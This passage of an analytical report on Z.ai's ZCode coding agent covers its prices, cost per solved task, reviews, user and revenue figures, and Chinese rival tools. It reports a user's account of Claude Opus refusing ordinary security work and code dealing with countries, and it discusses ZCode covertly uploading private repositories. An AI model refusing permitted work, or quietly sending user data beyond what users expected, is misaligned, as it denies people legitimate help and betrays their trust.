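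| Tool | Cheapest paid plan | Larger plans | Changes to 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZCode | GLM Lite, $18 | Pro $72, Max $160 | 2 better, 3 neutral |
| Claude Code | Claude Pro, $17–20 | Claude Max, from $100 | 1 neutral |
| Codex | ChatGPT Plus, $20 | – | 5 better, 3 neutral |
| Cursor | Pro, $20 | – | 6 better, 3 neutral |
| GitHub Copilot | Pro, $10 | – | 2 better |
| Google Antigravity | – | – | 1 better, 1 neutral (Google AI plans) |

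Z.ai's entry price was still $18 in November. TokenPlans recorded no changes for the worse among Z.ai's rivals in those seven weeks, so price rises before 20 September are unlikely, but its record doesn't cover the rest of the autumn. The record also begins three days after Z.ai switched to credits, so its count of Z.ai's changes omits the most important one.

ZCode itself is free, and newcomers still get the five-day trial, now with GLM-5.3 instead of GLM-5.2. GitHub Copilot also has a free tier, and most of its users never move to a paid one.

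Lushbinary put the price of the GLM Pro plan at about $15 and concluded that it was competitive with the cheapest plans from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two weeks later, Z.ai's launch page listed Pro at $72. Lushbinary had probably used an old promotional price or confused Pro with Lite. HyScaler, whose comparison is more accurate, found that Pro cost $50.40 a month even with the annual discount, two and a half times as much as Claude Pro, and that Max at $112 was comparable to Claude Max at $100.

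These prices are a poor guide to how much work each plan covers. Copilot's $10 now buys usage credits, and the $20 plans from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor have different limits, measured in different units. Z.ai's quota refills every five hours, but a busy developer reaches the weekly limit after five full refills. HyScaler overlooked that limit when it argued that the quota could let such a developer do more than a monthly allowance would.

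The plans would be hard to compare even if every company counted tokens in the same way, because models use different amounts for the same task. On Z.ai's Code Bench, Opus 4.8 wrote more than twice as many tokens per task as Fable 5. An Opus 4.8 plan with twice as many tokens as a Fable 5 plan would therefore cover fewer tasks. Some of those tasks would fail and still use tokens.

### The cost of a solved task

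The DeepSWE leaderboard avoids most of these problems because it records what each model's attempts cost at per-token prices and how many succeeded. Verdent reports an average cost per attempt of $3.99 for GLM-5.3 and $3.92 for GLM-5.2, but the newer model succeeded in 69 percent of its attempts, up from 44 percent. The cost per solved task therefore fell by about a third, from $8.90 to $5.80, even though Z.ai did not cut its prices.

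GLM-5.2 had been only about $2 cheaper per solved task than GPT-5.5, which solved far more tasks. GLM-5.3 was 46 percent cheaper than GPT-5.5 and solved about as many.

The comparison still leaves out the developer's time, which usually costs more than the tokens. Suppose someone who earns $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each attempt. That adds $10 to every attempt, successful or not, and the costs per solved task change considerably:

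| Model | Success rate | Tokens only | With ten minutes of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 69% | $5.80 | $20.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | $10.80 | $25.70 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44% | $8.90 | $31.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | $22.40 | $39.40 |

GLM-5.2 was cheaper than GPT-5.5 only if checking its work cost almost nothing. GLM-5.3 is cheaper even when the cost of checking is included. Because Z.ai's tokens were already cheap, most developers gained more from the improvement in reliability than they would have from any further discount.

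DeepSWE also shows roughly how far a subscription goes on hard problems. If its attempts have about the same mix of tokens as the example above, one attempt with GLM-5.3 uses about 2,400 credits at peak. That is more than Lite's five-hour allowance, so the agent would stop partway and wait. Off-peak, Lite would cover about eight attempts a week, five or six of them successful. That is roughly 75 cents per solved task, far less than any of these models costs by the token, but only about one solved task per working day.

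### Whether the price advantage grew

For developers who pay by the token, GLM's advantage over GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 grew between June and August because GLM-5.3 solved many more tasks at the same cost. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced those two models, and the newer ones may cost more or less per solved task. Z.ai's newest model can't be compared yet because it has no per-token price.

The price advantage shrank for new subscribers. The plan that started at about $3 a month in 2025 now costs $18, two dollars less than ChatGPT Plus, and includes less use than it did in July. For anyone who uses an agent most days, it is still much cheaper than paying Z.ai by the token. It is unclear whether it is cheaper than Claude Pro or ChatGPT Plus for the same work, because finding out would require running the same tasks on each plan until the allowance ran out.

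ZCode has also lost most of its price advantage over other harnesses that run GLM, keeping only the free idle-time tasks. By November Dragos could no longer find July's bonus quota in Z.ai's documentation, and the free nights with GLM-5.3-Flash had ended on 7 October. The extra allowance for GLM-5.4 doesn't seem to depend on ZCode, since Z.ai released the model on the same day in Trae, Qoder and other companies' tools.

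## Reviews, users and revenue, July to December 2026

When Z.ai launched ZCode worldwide, developers debated it on the forum Hacker News. The thread received 228 points within hours, but few commenters had used the app. One who had worked with it for several weeks, presumably since the June release, called it "a real workhorse". Another had tried it and gone back to OpenCode, an open-source agent that felt smarter to them. A third got the same connection error on about four out of five prompts.

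Several commenters were surprised that a company that publishes its models had kept its harness closed. One user, maxloh, refused to trust a closed agent from China, where the law obliges companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. Others answered that American tools deserved no more trust, or that they feared their own government more than a foreign one. Eleven weeks before ferstar found ZCode's uploads, another user, jen20, worried less about badly written software than about AI companies' incentive to "accidentally" collect whatever data they could reach.

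People also disliked the desktop format. SwellJoe, who runs agents in virtual machines to keep them away from personal files, saw no use for a desktop app. Others pointed out that ZCode can connect to a container or a remote machine. But the app itself still runs on the developer's own computer, as SwellJoe replied, and ZCode made its snapshots there.

The most detailed comparison with Claude came from InsideOutSanta, who ran GLM-5.2 in OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.8 was about twice as fast on average and much better at turning a vague description into a finished interface. GLM-5.2 never refused a task, while Opus regularly stopped at security work and, in one project, at any code that dealt with countries. Other users replied that Opus had done long security audits for them without complaint. InsideOutSanta usually had Opus write the code and GLM review it. The comparison is useful evidence about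 the model and the speed of Z.ai's servers, but it doesn't show whether ZCode is a good harness.

Two people complained that the GLM Coding Plan was often or always sold out, so Z.ai could not yet serve some of the customers the launch attracted. Another found that GLM-5.2 already worked well in existing harnesses and wasn't sure why the model needed its own. One developer, summarising the thread in notes on *ZCode*, likewise called the harness "the least interesting part" and said the low price of a strong model mattered most.

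### Two hands-on reviews

In *A deep dive into ZCode*, Flavio Copes tested the app on the repository of a personal website with more than 1,700 posts. Copes set GLM-5.3 to low effort and asked for up to four ways to improve the latest post. ZCode found broken links, a long section without a table of contents and an inconsistent time zone. Copes called the findings useful and judged ZCode "a useful second tool today, not an obvious replacement" for the usual set-up. The site sells sponsorships, though Copes doesn't name Z.ai as a sponsor.

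The test was easy because the agent only had to read and comment. It shows that ZCode can navigate a large project, but not that it can change one safely.

Copes also wrote that ZCode sends Z.ai "your prompts and relevant code". The review describes a version without custom subagents and doesn't mention the uploads, so Copes probably tested the app before the 19 September release of version 3.14.0. If so, ZCode may have been packaging the whole repository during the test. Even a careful reviewer could easily have missed this, because nothing in the chat showed it.

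Dragos is more enthusiastic and has a financial interest. Dragos discloses at the top of the November review, on the site Bitdoze, that it contains referral links, and one of its buttons leads to the GLM Coding Plan. Dragos calls ZCode "the one I keep coming back to", mainly because of Goal Mode. Most of the article explains settings and prices. It includes a Goal Mode test for readers to run, adding a short description file to a project, but gives no time, cost or failure rate for a real job.

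Dragos's list of drawbacks includes the small plugin selection and the end of support for older Macs, but not the uploads. The review mentions the uploads only as a "legacy snapshot/upload pipeline" that Z.ai had removed, so a reader who had missed the news in September would not learn that ZCode had copied private code.

Neither reviewer ran the same task in two harnesses, but Z.ai did in the test that gave ZCode a slightly higher pass rate than Claude Code. Securities Times' *智谱ZCode用户突破100万 推动复杂任务自主交付* reports Z.ai's finding that this advantage was greatest on complex tasks that involved several files and a final check. Z.ai also said that better caching made a subscriber's quota go about 30 percent further and that total usage nearly doubled. The near-doubling probably combines the 30 percent gain with July's promotional 1.5-fold bonus (1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95), in which case most of it came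 from the promotion.

### Two million users, loosely defined

Z.ai announced on 11 August that ZCode had passed one million users, and it reset every subscriber's weekly quota that day. Caijing cites a report by the brokerage Soochow Securities that the number had doubled by mid-September. That figure probably comes from Z.ai, which told analysts on 16 September that ZCode had more than two million users (李, 2026, *智谱分析师交流会*).

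None of these reports specifies whether "users" are registered, active or paying. Registered accounts are the most likely meaning, because ZCode asks for an account or an API key when it first starts and gives newcomers free tokens for signing in. If so, someone who tried it for one evening in July would still count in September. The two million figure is therefore better evidence of how many people were curious about ZCode than of how many worked with it.

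Z.ai's count of registered users for its whole model platform has the same weakness. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) puts it at more than four million in March. The company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* gives more than 5.8 million at the end of June and 7.4 million at the end of August. TechNode reported nearly seven million on 12 August, about two million more than in early July. That implies about five million in early July, well below the figure for the end of June, so the counts may follow different definitions.

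By 17 November the platform had more than ten million developers, according to Yicai's *智谱MaaS平台开发者数量突破1000万 GLM开源模型Token调用占比超60%* (2026). That total can include foreigners, people with two accounts and people who never came back, so it doesn't support the report's suggestion, based on a comparison with China's roughly ten million programmers, that the platform covers the whole profession.

ZCode gained its second million users in 36 days. At its average pace that summer, Z.ai's whole platform would have gained a little over 900,000 in the same time. Many of ZCode's new users probably already had Z.ai accounts and had used GLM in another tool, and some probably used ZCode only with another company's model. Otherwise, ZCode's new users would have accounted for all of the platform's growth.

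### Public work on GitHub

Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents, gets closer to measuring actual use by counting pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in public GitHub projects. By 18 October it had attributed 1,354 of them to ZCode, ranking it tenth among 47 agents. By 22 November the count had reached 2,119, and ZCode was still tenth.

Amplifying counts pull requests that name the agent in their description or come from an agent's own account or branch. It doesn't verify that ZCode did the work, and a label doesn't show how much the developer wrote. The count misses changes by ZCode that developers submit under their own names without a label. It also excludes private repositories, so it misses most commercial software, including projects like the one in ferstar's archive.

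Amplifying therefore calls its number a minimum. In the November sample, 115 people had opened the 432 most recent pull requests. That sample is hard to compare with ZCode's two million accounts, but together the figures suggest that very few ZCode users leave a public, labelled trace.

The share of this work from China rose from 44 percent in October to 64 percent in November, but the sample is probably tiny. The November percentages would fit a sample of 33 people, including 21 in China, three in Britain, two each in Canada, Colombia and Germany, and one in Egypt. Russia had 17 percent in October but wasn't among the top six countries in November. The figures show that ZCode has users both in China and abroad, but not whether foreign users left after the uploads became known.

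Repository owners accepted 84 percent of ZCode's pull requests in the eight weeks to 15 November. This rate is weak evidence of quality, because 94 percent of the accepted pull requests had no recorded review. In a sample from August, half were accepted within 20 minutes. Many developers were probably approving changes to their own projects.

### Before and after 18 September

Amplifying's figures allow a rough comparison of public use before and after ferstar's discovery. The site counted 744 pull requests in the eight weeks from 10 August and 1,096 in the eight weeks from 21 September. The periods overlap by two weeks, but they can be roughly separated using the running totals and weekly figures.

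| Period | Pull requests | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August to 20 September | about 520 | 86 |
| 21 September to 4 October | about 225 | 113 |
| 5 October to 15 November | about 870 | 145 |

Public work with ZCode grew by about two thirds between the six weeks before the affair and the six weeks that began in October. It didn't fall even in the first fortnight. The weekly count varies a lot, dropping from about 173 pull requests in the week to 11 October to 101 the week after, but the overall trend is clearly upward.

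This is good evidence that the affair did not drive away ZCode's most visible users, but it reveals little about trust in general, because people who work on public projects have the least to fear from an upload. Anyone can already read their code and its history, although an upload could still expose stray passwords and unpublished branches. The companies that Caijing describes as having banned ZCode in September mostly work in private repositories, so Amplifying would not detect their departure. ZCode might also have grown faster without the affair, since GLM-5.3 came out in August and Z.ai kept adding features.

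Dragos counted 8,638 stars and 2,695 forks on ZCode's GitHub page in mid-November, less than two months after Z.ai published the source code. These counts are weak evidence of use, because people can bookmark the code (a star) or copy it (a fork) without using the app. Some may have copied it to look for code that uploads data.

User growth on Z.ai's wider platform did not slow noticeably. The platform gained about 180,000 users a week in July and August and about 230,000 a week from then until mid-November. The growth rate was almost the same in both periods, at 2.7 percent a week. But the second period begins more than two weeks before the affair, and a count of registered users usually still includes people who have left.

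### ZCode beside its rivals

ZCode's two million users are about a tenth of the roughly 20 million that Techzine reported for GitHub Copilot in July. The gap in active users could be larger or smaller. Copilot's figures separate its 4.7 million paying customers from other users, but Z.ai's don't.

Revenue can be compared only between whole companies. Mo and Baptista reported that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July. That was about 40 times the rate Z.ai reported for August. Fortune later reported, from a securities filing, that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, which amounts to $68 billion a year. In December, Fortune reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI's annual rate was about $50 billion at the end of November.

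These sums include revenue from chatbots and sales to other software companies, so they don't measure what Claude Code or Codex earns. Company-wide revenue would be an even worse guide for Cursor and Antigravity, because SpaceX's includes rocket launches and Google's includes advertising. Amplifying's ranking compares the agents themselves, and ZCode's tenth place suggests that it is an established product but not one of the leaders in public work.

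### Revenue had taken off before the launch

Z.ai's revenue rose fivefold in the first half of 2026, to 954 million yuan ($142 million). ZCode's worldwide launch came the day after the half-year ended, so the launch didn't contribute to that growth. ZCode 3.0, the first version with Z.ai's own agent, had been out for only 17 days at the end of June.

The more recent figures are for annual recurring revenue (ARR), a company's current income expressed as a yearly sum. Eastmoney's *智谱 ARR 达到10 亿美元 半年增长 15 倍* (2026), a republished report based on anonymous sources, put Z.ai's ARR at $1 billion by July, up 15-fold in six months. Z.ai's managers later said it was $1.6 billion in August, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026), and on 16 September they reported $1.8 billion.

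| Time | ARR | New since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early July | $1.0 billion | GLM-5.2; ZCode's worldwide launch, days earlier |
| August | $1.6 billion | General sale of subscriptions at higher prices; GLM-5.3 |
| First half of September | $1.8 billion | GLM-5.3-Flash; a shop on Tmall |

Z.ai's ARR could differ greatly from the revenue in its accounts. 李 warns that the company's target of $3 billion for the end of 2026 is a management figure based on annualised orders. At $1 billion a year, Z.ai would have been taking in $83 million a month in early July, but its cloud business had averaged about $20 million a month in the first half. Very fast growth in June could explain part of this gap.

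Analysts seem to have been more cautious than the company. They expected 2026 revenue of five billion yuan, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). That leaves about $600 million for the second half. If ARR rose steadily from $1 billion to $3 billion and all of it became revenue, second-half revenue would be about $1 billion. However, the forecast is from August, when Z.ai's target was still $2.4 billion.

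### How much of the growth ZCode could explain

ARR grew by $800 million between early July and mid-September, while ZCode gained most of its two million users. A rough calculation suggests that those users account for only a small part of the growth. If 23.5 percent of them paid, the same share as at Copilot, and each bought the $18-a-month Lite plan, they would bring in about $100 million a year, or 6 percent of September's ARR. Even if all two million bought the plan, the total would be $432 million, or 24 percent.

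Some users surely bought the more expensive plans, which would raise these amounts. But many had subscribed before they installed ZCode, so Z.ai would have received their money anyway. One in four is also a generous guess for a two-month-old app with a free trial.

Subscriptions sold much faster in August, but the end of a sales limit explains this better than ZCode does. Until the end of July, Z.ai sold only 500 a day. 第一财经 reported that Z.ai opened sales on 31 July because it had expanded its computing capacity, and the company later told analysts that sales rose more than 15-fold. Measured against the old quota, that would be more than 7,500 a day. Some of these buyers had been waiting for months, and many may have wanted the plan for use with Claude Code or OpenCode.

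If Z.ai had kept up that pace until 16 September, it would have sold about 350,000 subscriptions, more than the 242,000 paying developers it had in March. Z.ai hasn't published the actual number. At $18 a month, 350,000 Lite plans would add about $76 million to ARR. The same number of Pro plans would add about $336 million at $80 a month, the price Copes found after GLM-5.3 came out. In either case, most of the $800 million must have come from somewhere else.

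Higher prices also contributed. In China, the Pro plan rose from 149 to 538 yuan a month (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*). A new Pro subscriber in August therefore brought in 3.6 times as much as one at the old price. On 2 September, Z.ai opened a shop on the Chinese shopping site Tmall to reach buyers beyond developer websites. It advertised the plan there for use with more than 20 coding tools, including ZCode.

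Customers who pay by the token probably account for much of the rest. According to the interim results, use of the whole platform grew more than 40-fold between the start of the year and the end of August, while use through the Coding Plan grew about 23-fold. If Z.ai measured both the same way, the plan's share of all use fell by roughly two fifths. The ten largest customers increased their daily use 98-fold. They are presumably companies that build GLM into their own products, and they don't need a free desktop app.

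ARR also includes orders from businesses in fields such as cybersecurity. Z.ai said these exceeded one billion yuan, about $150 million, within a month of GLM-5.3's release. The published accounts combine coding services and other sales of model access on one line, as Osawa notes in *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai's API Sales Surge in First Half*, so they don't show how much revenue comes from each. The interim results describe some of ZCode's functions but don't give its revenue.

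ZCode may still have helped in ways that don't appear in sales, such as by persuading subscribers to stay or reducing the computing power each task requires. To show this, Z.ai would have to publish how much subscribers use ZCode compared with other tools, and how many users of each renew. The company called ZCode the first choice of a million developers who write code with GLM, which only restated its user count.

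### GLM outside ZCode

Most people who used GLM-5.2 in June got it from companies other than Z.ai. According to 李, Z.ai told analysts that it could serve only about 10 percent of the demand after the release, and that other companies hosting the open weights handled most of the rest. A free coding agent couldn't have captured that demand, because Z.ai didn't have the chips to serve it.

GLM-5.3-Flash, too, was first widely used in other companies' products. Before its release, Z.ai offered the model anonymously, as Ox-Alpha, on OpenCode and the marketplace OpenRouter. It processed more than 62 trillion tokens there in six days and became the most used model on both. On Databricks, an American data platform, GLM models accounted for more than 60 percent of the tokens used with open-weight models as of 2 November, according to Yicai. That share had been rising since July. It excludes closed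 models such as Claude and GPT, so it does not show how GLM's usage compares with theirs.

Z.ai can now earn money from some of this use. GLM-5.2's licence let anyone host the model for free, but GLM-5.3's requires cloud companies with more than $10 billion in revenue to get Z.ai's permission and undergo a security review. Several of these companies have agreed to share their income from GLM, and Z.ai expected to book the first payments in October. It has not named the partners or published the terms. If these agreements work, Z.ai will depend less on getting developers to use its own app.

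### Chips, margins and the share price

Z.ai has spent heavily to end the shortage of computing power. It raised $4 billion in July and another $5 billion, in shares and debt, on 11 September. It estimates that the second sum pays for nearly 100,000 AI chips, 60 percent for serving customers and the rest for training and research. The company told analysts that computing power was no longer the main short-term limit on its growth.

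Z.ai is still unprofitable despite higher sales. Its net loss for the first half was 12 percent smaller than a year earlier, but its adjusted loss, which leaves out certain items, grew 12 percent to 1.96 billion yuan. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 50 to 26 percent. Z.ai used to earn most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, which costs it less than providing a cloud service.

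The cloud business's margin rose to about 25 percent, less than some of Z.ai's other claims would suggest. The company says its cost of processing a token fell by 80 percent between the start of the year and the end of August, while its average price per token doubled. Applied to the 2025 accounts, those two changes would give a margin of about 92 percent. Perhaps most of the saving came after June, or other costs rose. The second-half results should make this clearer.

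Investors reacted far more to the GLM-5.2 model than to ZCode. Z.ai's shares rose 26 percent in one day after the model's release and closed at HK$2,094, as Caixin's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026) reported on 18 June. Z.ai's market value fell below HK$800 billion on 2 July, the day after ZCode's launch, but probably more because early shareholders were about to gain the right to sell than because of the launch. By 1 September the shares were at HK$1,230, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026).

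The shares then fell by more than a third in under three weeks, to about HK$780 on Friday, 18 September. The upload affair can't have caused much of that fall, because Z.ai published its first apology that evening, after the Hong Kong exchange had closed. The new financing may have contributed, since issuing shares reduces existing owners' stakes. On Monday, the first trading day after the apology, the shares recovered from an early loss and closed at HK$794.

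## Coding tools from other Chinese labs

With two million users, ZCode is a medium-sized product by Chinese standards. Alibaba says its Qoder tools have more than eight million users, according to 钛媒体's *一间项目室里长出的Qoder* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent also sell coding tools, while Moonshot, Xiaomi, DeepSeek and MiniMax give theirs away.

The makers follow three broad strategies. The cloud companies sell editors that offer models from several firms. Most of the model labs publish an open-source program, usually for the terminal, to get more people to use their model. Z.ai sells a subscription to its own model and adds the tool for free.

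| Tool | Maker | First release | Licence | Price | Usage figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qoder | Alibaba | August 2025 | Closed | Subscription with credits | 8 million users, all Qoder products |
| Trae | ByteDance | January 2025 | Closed | Free and paid plans | Under 13.1 million visits in June 2026, Chinese edition |
| CodeBuddy | Tencent | July 2025 (editor) | Closed | Free and paid plans | – |
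| Qwen Code | Alibaba | July 2025 | Apache-2.0 | Free; model billed separately | – |
| Kimi Code CLI | Moonshot | 2025, as Kimi CLI | Open source | Free; model billed separately | 220 labelled public commits |
| MiMo Code | Xiaomi | June 2026 | MIT | Free; model billed separately | 9,000 GitHub stars within days |
| DeepSeek Harness | DeepSeek | August 2026 | MIT | Free; model billed separately | 1.54 million daily users |
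| MiniMax Code | MiniMax | Source code in September 2026 | MIT | Free; model billed separately | – |
| ZCode | Z.ai | December 2025 | Apache-2.0 source; closed official app | Free; GLM plan from $18 a month | 2 million users |

The usage figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the tools. The figures for Qoder, DeepSeek Harness and ZCode come from the companies that make those tools.

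### Editors from the cloud companies

Alibaba launched Qoder in August 2025 and had 100,000 users within five days. It has since added a terminal program, cloud agents, a phone app and a "digital employee" for businesses. Its eight million users are spread across all these products and include people who don't program.

Qoder had a Repo Wiki from the start, several months before Z.ai released the first Z Code. In June 2026 Alibaba let users of the Chinese edition choose which parts of a project the wiki should analyse, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qoder CN update log*. Alibaba also added goals and remote control from a phone to the Chinese edition on 7 July, less than a week after ZCode's worldwide launch. Like Z.ai, Alibaba charges in credits and gives a discount outside peak hours.

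The main difference is that Qoder's Chinese edition offers Alibaba's own Qwen models alongside GLM and Kimi. It had GLM-5.2 by 30 June. Alibaba keeps developers as customers whichever model they prefer, so it competes with ZCode while helping to spread Z.ai's GLM.

ByteDance offered Claude in Trae until Anthropic's 2025 rule on Chinese-owned companies. At Tencent, WorkBuddy, an agent for both office work and coding, has partly replaced CodeBuddy. Its desktop version came out in March 2026. WorkBuddy had 20.97 million visits in June, according to 钛媒体's *阿里距离AI Coding两连冠只差5个月*. That was 13.09 million more than Alibaba's comparable QoderWork, and more than QoderWork and Trae's Chinese edition combined. Visit counts don't measure how many people visited or whether they wrote any code.

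### Free programs that spread a model

Xiaomi released MiMo Code on 11 June 2026. Five people built it in 14 days from the open-source agent OpenCode, according to 雷峰网's *Mimo Code 爆火*. Some developers complained that a large company was getting publicity for other people's work, but OpenCode's licence allows such copies, and Xiaomi added some good ideas.

MiMo Code reduces the cost of summarizing long sessions. When a harness uses a subagent to record a session's state, it normally has to send the subagent the history as new text. MiMo Code instead starts the subagent with an exact copy of the main agent's prompt, so the servers can reuse the cached work. At GLM-5.3's prices, reading a history of 200,000 tokens this way would cost about 5 cents instead of 28. The lower cost lets MiMo Code save its progress when it has used 20, 45 and 70 percent of its context budget, well before the window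 is full.

To improve reliability, an optional mode has the model propose five possible actions at each step and pick the best one. 雷峰网 reports that this uses four to five times as many tokens and improves the SWE-bench Pro result by 10 to 20 percent. If that gain is relative, each solved task costs roughly 3.3 to 4.5 times as much. Few people would pay that for an expensive model, but MiMo-V2.6 Pro costs only $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens, according to Amplifying's *MiMo Code*. That is less than a third of GLM-5.3's input price and a fifth of its output price.

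DeepSeek's Harness is more ambitious. It is built from plugins, so developers can replace the model, the tools, the storage or even the agent loop without changing the rest. It also logs everything the model receives, so developers can replay a session and see why it went wrong. Such a log wouldn't have revealed ZCode's snapshots, because those never went to the model.

Version 0.1 of the Harness came out on 13 August and a desktop app on 29 September. By 4 November DeepSeek reported 1.54 million daily users and about 92 trillion tokens a day on its own API, according to Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*. Dividing the tokens by the users gives about 60 million tokens per user per day, or about 22 of the average agent tasks described earlier. Few people run that many tasks a day, so automated jobs or customers who use the API without the Harness probably account for much of the total.

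Even so, a count of daily users is more informative than ZCode's count of undefined "users". The Harness may well have overtaken ZCode within three months, although many people use the Harness for documents and research instead of programming. DeepSeek is also still experimenting. In November its team published a prototype that accepts development requests through GitHub or the workplace app Feishu, as TechNode's *DeepSeek team open-sources proactive coding agent research prototype* (2026) reported.

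MiniMax published the source of its terminal agent in September but kept the desktop app out of the repository, according to TechNode's *MiniMax open-sources MiniMax Code terminal coding agent* (2026). Developers can sign in with a MiniMax account or use another company's model. Amplifying recorded in August that Alibaba's Qwen Code is also free to install and that users pay for the model through an API key.

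Moonshot combines a free program with a subscription. Amplifying's *Kimi Code CLI* describes the terminal agent as free and open source, with support for models from Anthropic, Google and others. The comparison page *Amp Code vs Kimi Code* lists Kimi Code as part of the paid Kimi Membership. Both can be correct, since members use the free program with the model access included in their membership. Moonshot is also seeking business customers. On 3 December it added business workspaces and rules that an organisation can impose on its members, according to Releasebot's *Kimi Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

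ZCode is the only Chinese tool among the ten agents most active in public GitHub projects, according to Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*. This is partly because DeepSeek Harness and MiMo Code leave no mark that Amplifying can detect, so they can't rank highly however many people use them.

### How ZCode changed group

ZCode has belonged to more than one of these groups. The first Z Code, in December 2025, was a light editor for other companies' agents. From June 2026, ZCode was a closed app built around a GLM subscription. On launch day, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *ZCode* contrasted it with Xiaomi's open MiMo Code.

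Z.ai released ZCode's source code on 21 September, within days of the discovery of the upload affair, which moved ZCode closer to the open tools. It had kept the code closed for nine months until then, so its main reason was almost certainly to regain trust. The business didn't change, because subscribers still need the official closed app to get the discounts.

Moonshot's mix of an open program and a paid membership is now the closest Chinese equivalent to ZCode. Unlike Alibaba, neither Moonshot nor Z.ai has a large cloud business to fall back on if developers choose another model.

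### Is the money in coding subscriptions?

Revenue in the American market gives Chinese labs an obvious reason to want coding tools. Amplifying's index puts Claude Code's annual revenue at more than $2.5 billion in February 2026 and Cursor's at $4 billion in June. Many Chinese companies began to charge properly for their tools this year. ByteDance changed Trae's billing in February, Alibaba ended Qoder's long free offer in May, and Moonshot reduced its free allowance in July.

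The Chinese market was tiny before that, at 399 million yuan (about $56 million) in 2025, according to the research firm IDC. 雷峰网's *权威报告：阿里AI编程市场份额第一，超第二至第五名总和* (2026) reported Alibaba's share as 47.6 percent, or only about 190 million yuan. Alibaba expected its AI models and applications to pass an annual rate of 10 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, so Qoder's 2025 sales would be less than 2 percent of that.

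IDC counted only separate subscriptions to coding tools, leaving out API use, tools that came free with cloud servers and programs that companies built for their own staff. Z.ai came second with 11.5 percent, or about 46 million yuan, for CodeGeeX, its older coding assistant. In December 2025, Z.ai's own annualized figure for the GLM Coding Plan was more than twice that, so IDC seems to have left out most of the plan, perhaps because buyers used it in other companies' tools or lived abroad.

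Token sales, rather than subscriptions, might explain free tools such as DeepSeek Harness. DeepSeek raised its API prices when it released the Harness and the official version of its V4-Pro model, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Harness launches as open source rival to Claude Code*. A free agent that makes hundreds of requests per task brings in revenue for a company that charges by the token.

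Xiaomi has a weaker case for building its own agent because it didn't need one to find users for its cheap model, MiMo V2.5. In late August, developers were already using about 9.9 trillion tokens of the model a week on the marketplace OpenRouter, which Amplifying says was far more than the volume from MiMo Code.

Revenue is a good explanation for why Z.ai makes coding tools, since its income comes mainly from coding, and a plausible one for DeepSeek. Direct income from coding tools hardly matters to Alibaba yet, though Qoder may help it sell cloud services.

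### Do the labs want developers' data?

Coding agent sessions are useful for training because they record the developer's goal, what the agent tried, and test results showing whether it worked. After ZCode's uploads, many developers suspected that Z.ai wanted this data for training, though nobody has shown that it did.

The strongest evidence that a harness improves a model comes from Alibaba. The company uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen on programming tasks inside Qoder's harness, according to 钛媒体. The model therefore learns to use the tools and formats that customers will later give it. Ding Yu, who runs Qoder, said a company can hardly build a harness well if it has no connection to any model.

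DeepSeek links the two as well. 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek Harness 来了，它不想做下一个Codex* points out that DeepSeek tested the official version of V4 Flash in the Harness's minimal mode before releasing the Harness itself. That mode gives the model only a command line and a file editor, which makes it easier to see what the model can do without help.

But none of this requires customers' code. A lab can run its harness on public projects and invented tasks, as Z.ai did when it trained GLM-5 in more than 10,000 software environments. Alibaba's example is evidence that owning a harness helps to train a model, but it doesn't show that the company trains on what its users type.

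A lab also doesn't need its own harness to receive developers' data. When someone runs GLM inside Claude Code, Z.ai gets the prompts, the code in them and the test results. Z.ai could collect a few more signals through its own app, such as which changes the developer later undid. Most of the Chinese tools also accept other companies' models. If a developer connects MiMo Code to DeepSeek, the prompts go to DeepSeek, and Xiaomi learns nothing from them unless the program separately sends data to Xiaomi.

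Data may still be a motive, especially for companies whose terms let them train on customers' work, but the public evidence for developing the model and the harness together is much stronger.

### Did American restrictions create the demand?

Chinese developers have fewer foreign coding tools to choose from than developers elsewhere. *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026) reported that in July 2026 China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry oversees, warned that several versions of Claude Code contained a "back door". This was the hidden check for Chinese users that Anthropic had just admitted to. Analysts expected Trae, Qoder, CodeBuddy and ZCode to benefit, according to *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026).

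Alibaba had already told its staff on 3 July that they could no longer use any Anthropic product at work from 10 July, and it recommended its own tool, Qoder, instead. This gave Qoder a large group of users, so security may not have been Alibaba's only reason. The national warning told organisations to remove the affected versions or upgrade to a repaired one, which was milder than the headlines suggested.

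The timing doesn't support the newer American restrictions as the original reason Chinese companies built coding tools. Trae, Qwen Code and Qoder all came out before Anthropic extended its ban to Chinese-owned companies abroad in September 2025. Xiaomi released MiMo Code the day before Washington's order on Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek was hiring for its agent team by 21 May, according to Liu in *China's DeepSeek Starts Hiring for AI Coding Agent Team*. Anthropic and OpenAI were already refusing customers in China before the newer restrictions, so there was some unmet demand. The newer restrictions probably brought Chinese tools more users.

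Restrictions explain even less of the demand abroad. The newsletter Invenew reports that Chinese models have accounted for more than 30 percent of the tokens US companies buy through OpenRouter in every week since 8 February 2026, with a peak near 46 percent. The average over twelve months was 11 percent. These companies could buy Claude and GPT throughout but chose cheaper models for part of their work. OpenRouter attracts people who compare prices, so the share among all American companies is surely lower.

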